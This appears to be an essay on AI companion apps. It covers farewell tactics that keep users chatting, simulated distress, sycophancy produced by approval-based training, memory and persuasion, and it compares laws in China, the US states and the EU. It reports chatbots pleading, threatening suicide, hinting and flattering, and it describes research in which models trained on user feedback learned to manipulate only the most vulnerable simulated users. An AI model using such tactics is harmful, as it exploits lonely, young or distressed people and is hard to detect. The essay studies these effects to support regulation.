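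The researchers then read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. If an operator counts these replies as engagement, its figures include people's attempts to leave.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. This undermines the defence that people stay because they are enjoying themselves.

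Customers punish only the cruder kinds of such behaviour. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange and rated the company behind it. Intention to stop using the app averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after a plea about neglect and 74 after a threat to hold the user back. After the hint it was 43, no higher than after the neutral goodbye, although readers rated the hint as more manipulative. Competition may therefore discourage pleas and threats but not the hint, which is the most effective tactic.

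The HBS AI Institute summary adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people talking if they sense an intent to manipulate them. This gives alert adults some defence, but a nine-year-old or a person with dementia is less likely to notice the intent.

### Being needed

De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that simulated distress exploits people's urge to care for others as well as their need for comfort. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek protection when they are upset, from the caregiving system, which leads them to protect someone else who seems upset. A celebrity or a treasured object can engage the attachment system but rarely the caregiving system. A companion that says it will be lonely engages both, so a user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also abandons something that seems to need them.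 De Freitas thinks adolescents may be especially susceptible, along with older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

Users' accounts fit this argument. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion on Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, kept asking each morning whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. She suspected that the platform was partly nudging her to chat, but she also thought that he might need company more than she did. Another participant told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation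 was no longer about his tiredness.

In the worst case, a Character.AI user wanted to break up with a companion that insulted her and objected to her clothes. The companion begged her to stay and threatened to kill itself if she left. Another user had based the character on a figure with a mental illness from a book the woman did not know, so the threat may have been faithful to the source. She knew the companion was not real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another.

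Pressure to return can reach people outside the app. While one participant was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another participant had hesitated to delete Replika after an emotional farewell. When she logged in again several years later, the companion told her it had missed her.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews show that companions do this, but not that it was designed. The study also does not show how common this behavior is, because some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships with companions and all of them chose which conversations to share.

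De Freitas's experiments give the caregiving argument little support so far. The plea about neglect was the weakest of the five tactics, and guilt did not explain any of the tactics' effects. He replies that people feel little responsibility for a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. His theory predicts that pleas will work better on people who are already attached. It also predicts that a sense of responsibility for the companion, and not only the comfort it gives, will help explain why some users withdraw from other people. Neither prediction has been tested. If the second is right, removing simulated distress could protect users' friendships without making the companion less warm.

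### How the tactics pay, and how they can arise by accident

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras, so most of them gain when users stay longer. In 2025, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every audited app except Flourish sold premium features. The business model does not fully explain how often an app manipulates users, since Chai had both advertisements and premium features but the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps.

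One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. She used them up quickly during arguments and then had to pay for more.

Those quarrels could arise without anyone at the company planning them. Suppose an operator scores each reply by how many messages the user sends next, then trains the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Based on the experiment's averages, a polite goodbye would score 0.23 and a hint 3.6. Over thousands of conversations, this training would teach the model to hint, even if the engineers never read the replies. An app that promotes its most-used characters could have the same effect, because a clingy character that keeps people talking would rise in the rankings. De Freitas and his colleagues could not tell whether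 the replies in their audit came from such training, from developers' instructions or from something else.

A model may also behave this way without being trained for engagement, because the writing it learned from includes many jealous lovers and tearful partings. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten general language models a character to play and had a second model, acting as the user, press each of them toward a particular harm. The tested models were not told which harm was at issue or instructed to keep the user talking. On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe when the model replied once and 28.1% when it replied seven times. The averages for individual models varied widely, from about 4% to 43%. These figures cover 13 kinds of harm, from sexual content to manipulation and control, and the study did not examine goodbyes separately.

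An operator could remove much of the incentive to pressure users into staying if it trained the model and set staff targets without counting anything that happens after a user says goodbye. It would still have to check whether the model had learned to pressure users from the fiction in its training data.

### Selling inside the conversation

A companion can also use the bond to sell things. Suppose a widower mentions his bad back, and his companion replies that it worries about him and recommends a particular mattress. He cannot tell whether a manufacturer paid for the suggestion. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should prohibit companions from promoting products without disclosure, even in paid apps. People confide in a companion on the understanding that they are in a relationship, and hidden advertising uses their trust for a transaction they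 do not know they have entered. Figueroa concedes that a single advertisement may look trivial, but argues that the harm arises when the practice spreads to millions of conversations. The paper makes a legal argument and does not measure how much users lose.

A label would give the widower the missing fact, but a person with dementia might not understand it, and a devoted user might buy the mattress anyway to please her companion. A stricter rule would bar the companion itself from promoting products, as the code for the robot ElliQ partly does, and let the operator advertise elsewhere on the screen.

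Companies can also use a companion to get users to spend more on it. Figueroa cites press reports of a man who ran up $10,000 in charges for a virtual girlfriend before his wife found out. Consumer law offers a partial precedent for limits. Some dating services sent people notices of romantic interest to draw them back or sell them a subscription. Chen and Hiniker describe a permanent order that the Federal Trade Commission obtained against one company, Match Group, restricting deceptive advertising and requiring easier cancellation. A message telling a lapsed subscriber that her companion misses her has the same commercial purpose, but it is harder to prosecute as deception because she may know that software sent it.

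### What the rules catch

China has the most direct rule on leaving, and it covers users of every age. According to Latham & Watkins, operators must provide convenient ways to exit, such as a button, a spoken command or a keyword. Once a user asks to leave, the operator must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The rule covers a chatbot's teasing hints as well as its tearful pleas to stay, because a regulator only has to check whether the service stopped. It is less clear whether "I should really get some sleep" counts as a request to exit, and the rule does not obviously cover a notification sent the next morning.

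China's separate ban on emotional manipulation is narrower, because it covers only manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Persuading a user to chat for ten more minutes probably wouldn't violate it, but getting them to buy an expensive virtual gift to appease a chatbot that acts upset might. Operators must also let parents restrict minors' purchases.

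New York's law restricts what a chatbot may say to anyone whom the operator has not established to be an adult. The text published by the New York State Senate forbids "emotional appeals", whether or not the user prompted them, which covers pleading and sulking. A neutral "one more thing before you go" could still be allowed, because it expresses no emotion. The clause on engagement does not clearly forbid it either. That clause bans outputs that optimise engagement in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails, so an operator whose guardrails do not mention goodbyes could argue that the message supersedes none of them.

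Another clause bars a chatbot from encouraging a user to keep their conversations secret, isolate herself or avoid seeking help from professionals or "appropriate adults". It plainly covers a chatbot that says "don't tell your mum about us". Subtler isolation is harder to catch. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants was upset that her parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised always to stand by her. It presented itself as the one who understood, without telling her to hide anything or avoid anyone. None of New York's clauses mentions spending.

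Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, bans simulated distress, which would cover companions that claim to be lonely or abandoned. That is the right target if De Freitas is correct about caregiving, but the ban would miss the tactic that held people longest in his experiment, because it used a hint rather than distress. Most of the other state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare also address attempts to maximise minors' engagement, for example by offering points or rewards.

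A simpler rule would cover all six tactics in the table. After a clear goodbye, the companion may send one short reply that contains no question, no new topic and no claim about its own feelings. "Good night, sleep well" would be allowed. The rule should apply only when the user herself is leaving the conversation, so that a knight in a story can still beg a princess to stay. Notifications would need a second rule, like the one in California's SB 1119.

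### When a goodbye may mean suicide

Suppose a 16-year-old has been telling her companion that she is a burden to everyone, and then writes, "Anyway, goodbye. Thank you for everything." Under the simple rule, the companion would wish her good night, when almost anyone would want it to ask what she meant.

Companion apps may help some suicidal users, which is some reason to keep the conversation open. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, and they don't show that pleading with users to stay helps. A companion that begs a suicidal girl to stay for its sake adds its supposed needs to the burdens she already feels.

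Current rules handle this case awkwardly. In China, the duty to stop when asked conflicts with the duty to intervene when a user's life is in danger. The duty to intervene should clearly take priority, and the rule should say so. Oregon requires further intervention only if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, which someone who has just said goodbye may not do.

New York's law could even make it harder for a companion to interpret a minor's goodbye. It forbids a chatbot to use information about a minor's mental health that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, and the clause has no exception for safety. If the girl described a plan on Tuesday, the companion could not legally use it to interpret her goodbye on Wednesday. The European Commission's proposal includes a safety exception.

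A filter for suspicious phrases could not separate care from manipulation. "Before you go, are you thinking about killing yourself?" starts much like the hint that held people longest in the experiment. A rule could instead allow a companion to continue after a goodbye on these conditions:

- Something the user has said or done suggests a danger to her life. Her wish to leave is not enough.
- The reply concerns her safety, makes no claim about the companion's feelings and holds nothing back to make her curious.
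- It directs her to a person, such as a crisis counsellor or someone in the house, and offers to connect her at once.
- She can still close the app at any moment.
- The operator shows no advertising or offers during the exchange and leaves it out of its engagement figures.

Some people who only want to go to bed will get an unnecessary safety question when they say goodbye. Answering it takes a few seconds, which is acceptable if the check sometimes reaches a person in danger. The greater risk is that an operator will treat every goodbye as a possible emergency because that keeps people in the app. The operator should therefore record which words prompted each check and report how often the checks occur. A regulator has reason to read the transcripts if checks follow a fifth of all goodbyes.

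The girl may leave whatever the chatbot says, and any further help then has to come from outside the conversation. SB 1119 lets Californian operators choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child to a crisis line. The connection helps only if she is still there to use it, so the operator should notify the parent after an unanswered goodbye.

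## Limits on memory, personalisation and agreement

A companion can recognise that a goodbye signals danger only if it has a record of what the user said in earlier conversations. The same record lets it ask how an exam went, but also lets it flatter the user or sell to them more effectively. Companions adapt to users through memory and agreement. Memory carries facts about one person from one conversation to the next. Agreement is a tendency that the model acquires in training and shows to everyone, whether or not it has stored information about them. An operator can switch off memory in its own software, but usually has to change the model's training to make the model less agreeable.

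### How a companion remembers

Memory depends on what the operator's software stores and which parts it adds to the model's prompt. One common store is a profile. While the user chats, a language model writes short notes of facts that seem lasting, such as "has a brother called Sam", and the software adds the whole profile to every prompt. The other store is an archive of past conversations, which soon grows too long to add in full, so the software has to search it.

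The search usually works by meaning. A separate model turns each stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's new message. If *q* is the list for the new message and *e* the list for a stored passage, the software calculates

similarity = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| |*e*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software adds the few highest-scoring passages to the prompt, and the model processes them like any other text.

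Each stage can fail. Suppose a nine-year-old mentions that peanuts make her throat swell, and the next day asks for a biscuit recipe. The note-writing model may have classed the remark as unimportant and not recorded it. If the remark is only in the archive, the search may instead retrieve last month's chat about baking with her grandmother because it matches her question more closely. A profile avoids the search problem but goes out of date, and its notes lose context. "I hate my mum", written after one quarrel, can become "has a difficult relationship with her mother" and affect every later reply about home.

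Being remembered feels like being known because remembering usually takes people some effort. A friend who asks after your cat by name has paid attention and probably cares. Software can easily recall such details for millions of users, but each of them may react as they would to the friend. Roeingh observes that a companion that remembers an argument, a favourite song or a recurring fear can seem like someone who knows the user. A shared past was also one of the three sources of attachment in the study of teenagers' Reddit posts.

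An operator can reduce this impression without deleting anything. "Your saved notes list a peanut allergy" protects the child as well as "I remember you can't have peanuts, because I know you", and describes what happened more accurately. California's SB 1119 moves in this direction by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to understand a child through a special or unique relationship, according to the final text reproduced by CalMatters.

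### How training on approval teaches agreement

To use people's choices between sample replies in training, developers build a second model, the reward model, that predicts them. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the reward model will score the agreeable reply about 0.41 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its original behaviour. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β), or about 58 when β is 0.1, a common setting. A chatbot that had agreed half the time would then agree about 58 times for every time it did not. Real training falls short of this ideal and uses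 other signals too, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a set of human choices between replies and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people picked. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. All five assistants in the study were sycophantic. For example, they would abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it.

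In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

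In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of users simulated by other language models. Even when only 2% of these users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that any company's training has. A model could therefore look safe on average and still harm the people least able to resist. A stored note such as "lives alone, takes my advice" would make those people easier to identify.

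### What agreement does to judgement and reliance

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often models side with users and what happens when they do. They compared 11 models with people who had responded to similar accounts of personal conduct. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts the average difference at 49% in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators.

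Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested the effects of sycophantic chatbot replies. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute described in writing and read a chatbot's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

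An exploratory analysis by Cheng and colleagues suggests a reason. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. A chatbot that discusses only the user could therefore do this damage without praising them.

The experiments measured adults' intentions after short exchanges. Repairing a relationship is also not always the right outcome. A 17-year-old whose boyfriend reads her messages and decides who she can see is better off if a chatbot makes her less willing to apologise to him. But the effect appeared across a broad population, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. This supports limiting sycophancy for users of every age.

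Users are also poor judges of sycophancy. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. Participants preferred the supportive chatbots, and talking to them left participants with more extreme views and more certainty. They considered the supportive chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. An operator that relied on users' ratings to detect sycophancy would probably judge the supportive chatbots to be the less sycophantic ones.

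Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user had expressed sadness. A companion app trained for warmth may thus be least reliable with users in distress, such as a grieving widower who has stopped taking his heart pills because he feels fine without them.

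Memory seems to increase agreement in some models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' responses with and without this material. User profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models became more likely to echo a user's general outlook only when they could correctly infer it from the material. The exact figures are uncertain with 38 people, but the pattern suggests that storing a user's opinions is riskier than storing facts such as her allergies.

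Developers can reduce sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. Many users disliked the new model's manner, and within days the company gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. Newer models have replaced all those mentioned here, so these scores indicate the size of the problem but not how any chatbot on sale in December 2026 behaves.

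### How the rules word a limit on memory

New York's clause on information more than twelve hours old is the strictest. The New York State Senate's text covers physical health and "matters personal to the user" as well as mental health. It also bars using such information from a previous session, which will usually matter more than the time limit because most people close an app long before twelve hours are up. The bill does not define a session, so a user who closes the app to answer the door and reopens it two minutes later may have started a new one.

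The clause restricts use but not storage, so an operator can keep years of a child's confidences as long as the chatbot does not draw on them. It covers resumed conversations as well as profiles and archives. If a child continues yesterday's conversation, the software normally sends the earlier messages to the model, but the chatbot may no longer use any personal matter in them.

The clause also applies to older people. If it covers ElliQ, and a woman of 80 has not completed an age check, the robot could not use the list of pills she gave it on Monday to remind her on Tuesday.

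The European proposal has an exception for safety, but its default bar on reuse is broader because it also covers any analysis derived from a minor's earlier interactions. Otherwise, a company could delete a girl's messages but keep the conclusion that she is insecure about her weight. According to Roeingh, the reasons in the proposal's recital 32 are that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

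Zarkos (2026) stresses in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that the article would restrict memory by default, not ban it. Europe's general data protection law already governs whether a company may process a child's data. Article 14 would also govern whether the product may carry a relationship from one conversation into the next. How much it protects children will depend on who can change the default, since a lonely 14-year-old would have a strong reason to change it if allowed to do so alone.

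In California only a parent can switch memory on, so it stays off if no parent's account is linked to the child's. SB 1119's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, maintain the device's configuration or apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. The exclusion for preferences covers harmless choices such as large type, but it could become a loophole if an operator argues that a child prefers a companion that remembers her secrets.

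The limits are looser for users aged 16 and 17. An operator may store their conversations so they can continue them later, if it does not use those conversations to build "durable profiles". The text also seems to allow full memory by default at this age if the operator has effective controls, for example to stop the system from using memory to recall or extend earlier conversations on high-risk topics. This fits Zarkos's point that safeguards should vary with age because children's capacities grow, and that maximum parental control is not always desirable.

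An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, included an "ephemeral mode" that would have permanently deleted a child's conversations from the operator's systems within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. This would have protected children from leaks and later misuse better than New York's clause or California's final text, which both let the operator keep the data.

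A federal bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would instead let chatbots personalise replies to minors using only recently collected data, according to a summary from Senator Markey's office. Under any such time limit, a chatbot could still use whatever a child said recently, however intimate, but not an older fact that is still important.

### The allergy and the disclosure

In the first example, the nine-year-old who mentioned her peanut allergy on Tuesday asks for a biscuit recipe on Wednesday. In the second, a 15-year-old boy writes late at night that he would rather be dead, and the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line. The next morning he asks for help with a message offering his guitar to a friend. The request is ordinary on its own, but after what he said the night before, giving away a treasured possession is a recognised warning sign of suicide.

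| Rule | May the chatbot use the allergy? | May it use the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | No | No |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Probably, for safety | Yes, for safety |
| California SB 1119 | Yes, for safety | Yes, for safety |
| China's ban on excessive catering | Yes, as the ban concerns agreement | Yes, for the same reason |

In New York the allergy problem is manageable. The chatbot can ask about allergies each time a child wants a recipe, or suggest one without nuts. The clause also covers only information "acquired from the user", so if the girl's mother enters the allergy when she sets up the app, the chatbot can apparently use it every day.

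The disclosure is much harder to deal with, because the morning conversation is a new session and the chatbot has to treat the guitar as an ordinary request. If the boy had left the conversation open overnight, the chatbot could have used his words until eleven in the morning. It can't ask how he is feeling either, because another clause forbids questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. The operator therefore has to do whatever it can that night. Its staff might still be able to act on the disclosure the next day, since the memory clause governs what the chatbot does during a conversation, but a cautious lawyer could advise against it.

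The European exception would let the chatbot connect the guitar with the night before and ask the boy whether he is safe. It is less clear whether the exception covers the allergy, because "safety" might mean physical safety in general or only protection from serious dangers such as suicide. A sensible regulator would include a potentially fatal allergy.

In California both facts fall outside the definition of persistent memory, so the chatbot may use them even with memory switched off. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the controls on high-risk topics still allow the chatbot to use a disclosure to protect the user, but not to resume an earlier conversation about wanting to die. An operator that has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed, must also keep for at least three years any record of a conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm.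 That record may help a family or a court, but the rule does not require the chatbot to consult it.

All these exceptions allow a chatbot to remember but don't require it to. An operator that switches off memory complies with the memory rules in New York, California and the European proposal, and avoids the expense of building a separate store for safety. The boy is then no better off in California than in New York. A legislature that wants chatbots to notice the guitar has to require operators to carry a recent disclosure of suicidal thoughts into the next conversation.

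### How the rules word a limit on agreement

New York prohibits outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" but defines neither word. The ban has no threshold, so it might cover telling the girl with the allergy "well done for checking the label". When the boy discloses his suicidal thoughts, a good counsellor might say "it took courage to tell me that", but a cautious operator could remove that reply as flattery.

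California's final text calls for reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which would permit both of those sentences. But it doesn't cover agreement. Suppose the girl says she must have outgrown her allergy because she ate one peanut last week and was fine. The reply "That makes sense, you can probably have the biscuits" contains no flattery, but it could kill her. New York's word "sycophancy" should cover that reply. In California, it would have to fall under the operator's general duty to assess and reduce the risk of foreseeable physical harm.

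The June draft of SB 1119 called a reply sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. This definition covered agreement as well as praise, and it identified the commercial motive. But a prosecutor would have had to show how a reply affected engagement and what it was likely to do to a child's judgement. Legislators ended up with wording about lavish praise, which is easier to enforce because anyone can spot such praise in a transcript. However, the replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did harm by taking the user's side.

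China's ban on catering excessively to users fits agreement better than California's term "praise" does. It would cover telling the girl what she wants to hear about the biscuits. It would also cover a companion that accepted the boy's claim that his family would be happier without him, although rules on suicide content should already prevent that. But "excessively" is hard to apply, because a chatbot that always takes a lonely man's side against his sister may seem supportive in each conversation and excessive only over a year.

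The law firm CMS reports that education standards in Britain warn against chatbot sycophancy and phrases such as "You can trust me" and "No one else will understand". The standards instead encourage messages suggesting that a pupil ask a classmate or teacher.

Most of these rules apply to outputs, although the tendency to agree comes from training. Roeingh notes that Article 14 of the European proposal does not expressly address how developers train their models. A prompt instruction to be honest has to work against the tendency to agree that the model learned in training. A rule on training could bar developers from using the approval of minors, or of users in distress, as a reward. This would stop companies from teaching a model what pleases the people who are easiest to harm, but some sycophancy would remain because paid raters also like agreement. Developers would also learn less about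 which replies minors and users in distress find clear or useful.

### Memory that users can see and edit

Since 2024 ChatGPT has kept a list of saved memories that users can read, delete or switch off. A companion app could go further and show the notes that shaped each reply beside it. A widower who saw "wife died in March" next to an offer of a premium subscription would know that the app had used his bereavement to make the offer. He could also correct mistakes in the notes without losing the continuity he values.

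When a user deletes information, the system has to delete every copy of it and anything inferred from it. Removing only the visible note gives users a false sense of control. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete a memory saved from it, which many users would not expect. The same fact may also be stored in several other places in the archive, and an analysis of the user's mood may remain after every copy is deleted.

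This option makes being remembered less pleasant, since a companion that displays its notes seems more like a record-keeping system. More seriously, it protects users less, because it relies on them to manage the list well. The boy might delete his disclosure the next morning out of embarrassment. A man with dementia cannot check whether "does not want visits from his son" is something he said, something he meant, or a software error. If his daughter manages the list for him, she can read whatever he has confided and could add notes that serve her own interests. A parent who reads a teenager's list may discover that she is gay before she is ready to tell anyone. For these users, a parent or carer should be able to switch categories of memory on and off without reading the notes themselves.

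### Memory for safety only

An operator could instead keep a small separate store for allergies, disabilities that affect how the user communicates, and recent signs of danger. The software would consult it only when a request made it relevant. For the boy, the store might hold the date and the words "disclosed suicidal thoughts", but not the conversation. For a few weeks, the entry would make the chatbot quicker to ask whether he was safe. The chatbot would never use the entry to open a conversation or to make him feel known.

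Such a store would handle both examples well, but it would lose nearly everything else that users like about memory. A child would have to explain every evening that her parents live apart, and a bereaved woman would have to say again that her husband is dead. Repeating these facts could hurt them more than having the system remember. Some of these users would move to an app with fewer limits.

It would also concentrate the most sensitive facts in one place. A leaked list of children who have talked about suicide would be worse than a leaked archive of everyday chats. Children who know that the chatbot keeps such disclosures may stop making them, especially if a parent might hear of it. Operators would also be tempted to add other risk factors, such as loneliness and family conflict, and the store would soon become an ordinary profile. The law should therefore list what the store may contain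 and set when each entry expires, since an allergy may need to be kept for years but a disclosure only for weeks.

### Adapting to how users read but not to what they think

A third possibility is to separate the form of a reply from its content. The system could remember that a boy reads at an eight-year-old's level, that a woman needs large type, or that a man with aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke, does better with short questions. It would use this to change vocabulary, sentence length and speed. It would not record the user's opinions or adjust its conclusions to them.

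The study by Jain and colleagues gives some support to removing users' opinions from memory, since models echoed people's outlook only when the models could infer it. Removing opinions would also remove much of the material for personalised persuasion. But the user can state her opinions again in the current conversation, and the model will still have its trained tendency to agree. This approach therefore limits only the sycophancy that memory adds, and the rest has to be addressed in training.

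Form and content are also hard to separate. A simpler answer leaves things out, and somebody has to choose what. If a chatbot tells a weak reader that a medicine "is safe" and tells a strong reader that it is safe for most people but not with alcohol, the weak reader gets worse advice, not just simpler wording. Simplified answers would have to keep every warning. Some beliefs also have to affect the answer, as when a Muslim child asks what she can eat at a party. A rule could allow the system to remember that she does not eat pork but forbid it to tailor its account of religion to please her.

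These limits rule out a companion that shares the user's tastes and takes his side. A man who has supported the same football team for fifty years may enjoy a chatbot that commiserates with him when it loses, and this harms no one. The restriction is acceptable for a child's homework helper, but harder to justify for a competent adult who knows he is talking to a machine. He could be allowed to turn on shared enthusiasms while the chatbot continued to contradict him about his heart pills.

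## Limits on influencing opinions and decisions

Most people would want a companion robot or chatbot to correct a man's mistake about his heart pills, even though that means trying to change what he does. Fewer would want it to change how he votes or what is in his will. A limit on influence has to distinguish between these cases, which is hard because almost any useful answer influences the person who asked for it.

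### Five ways to answer a widow

Suppose a 78-year-old widow who lives alone and talks to her companion most evenings asks it whether to sell her house. The companion could influence her in at least five ways.

| Kind of influence | Possible reply | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a fact | "A house on your street sold in May for £310,000." | Gives her something she can check |
| Giving a reason | "A flat would spare you the stairs, which hurt your knee." | Connects a fact to the choice and leaves her to weigh it |
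| Offering an opinion | "I think you should sell." | Relies on her trust in the companion |
| Nudging | "I've pencilled in a valuation for Saturday. You can always cancel." | Makes one option easier and leaves the others open |
| Manipulating | "I lie awake picturing you at the bottom of those stairs." | Uses her fear and her fondness for the companion in place of reasons |

Whether a reply is fair depends on more than its form. If the companion mentions the house that sold in May but leaves out the one that has stood empty for a year, it misleads the user without saying anything false. "I think you should sell" is blunter, but she can at least see that it is a recommendation and ask why. Booking a valuation for Saturday is helpful if she has been meaning to arrange one for months, but otherwise presumptuous. All five replies look worse if an estate agent pays the operator for each valuation.

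### How strongly chatbots persuade

Most of the evidence comes from politics, because researchers can easily ask people's views on an issue before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models had instructions to persuade them, and the conversations averaged nine minutes. Compared with a control group, agreement with the model's side rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the average condition, and by an estimated 15.9 points in the most persuasive conditions. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

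Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Supplying information and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. But the models became less accurate when they made more claims. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

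A companion could therefore steer the widow without offering an opinion. A dozen plausible claims about roof repairs, heating bills and falling prices might influence her more than "I think you should sell", and she could hardly check them all in an evening.

In the same experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, less than many people feared. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect. In that study, 900 Americans debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents were given basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of bringing the participant closer to its side. Without it, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is more reliable, because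 it draws on far more people and directly compares models with and without personal information. But both studies took that information from a short questionnaire, and neither tested a companion that knows more intimate details, such as a widow's fear of the stairs since her husband fell on them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people, including champion debaters. The AI raised agreement by about 14 points, while the debaters raised it by 9.7, even after training against the AI that had beaten them. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after about a minute and a half, to match the debaters' pace, its lead disappeared. An operator could copy this limit, which reduced persuasion by roughly 30% without forbidding any topic or opinion. In another experiment, the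 AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity, so its influence extends to spending.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), however, reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

Persuasion is also much weaker when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant to use for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard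 deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and the group rated the assistant as more biased and was less inclined to keep using it.

The widow, however, raised the subject herself, and a side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed either to be balanced or to present social media favourably. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An operator that wanted to influence house sales would only have to slant the answers given to people who ask about selling.

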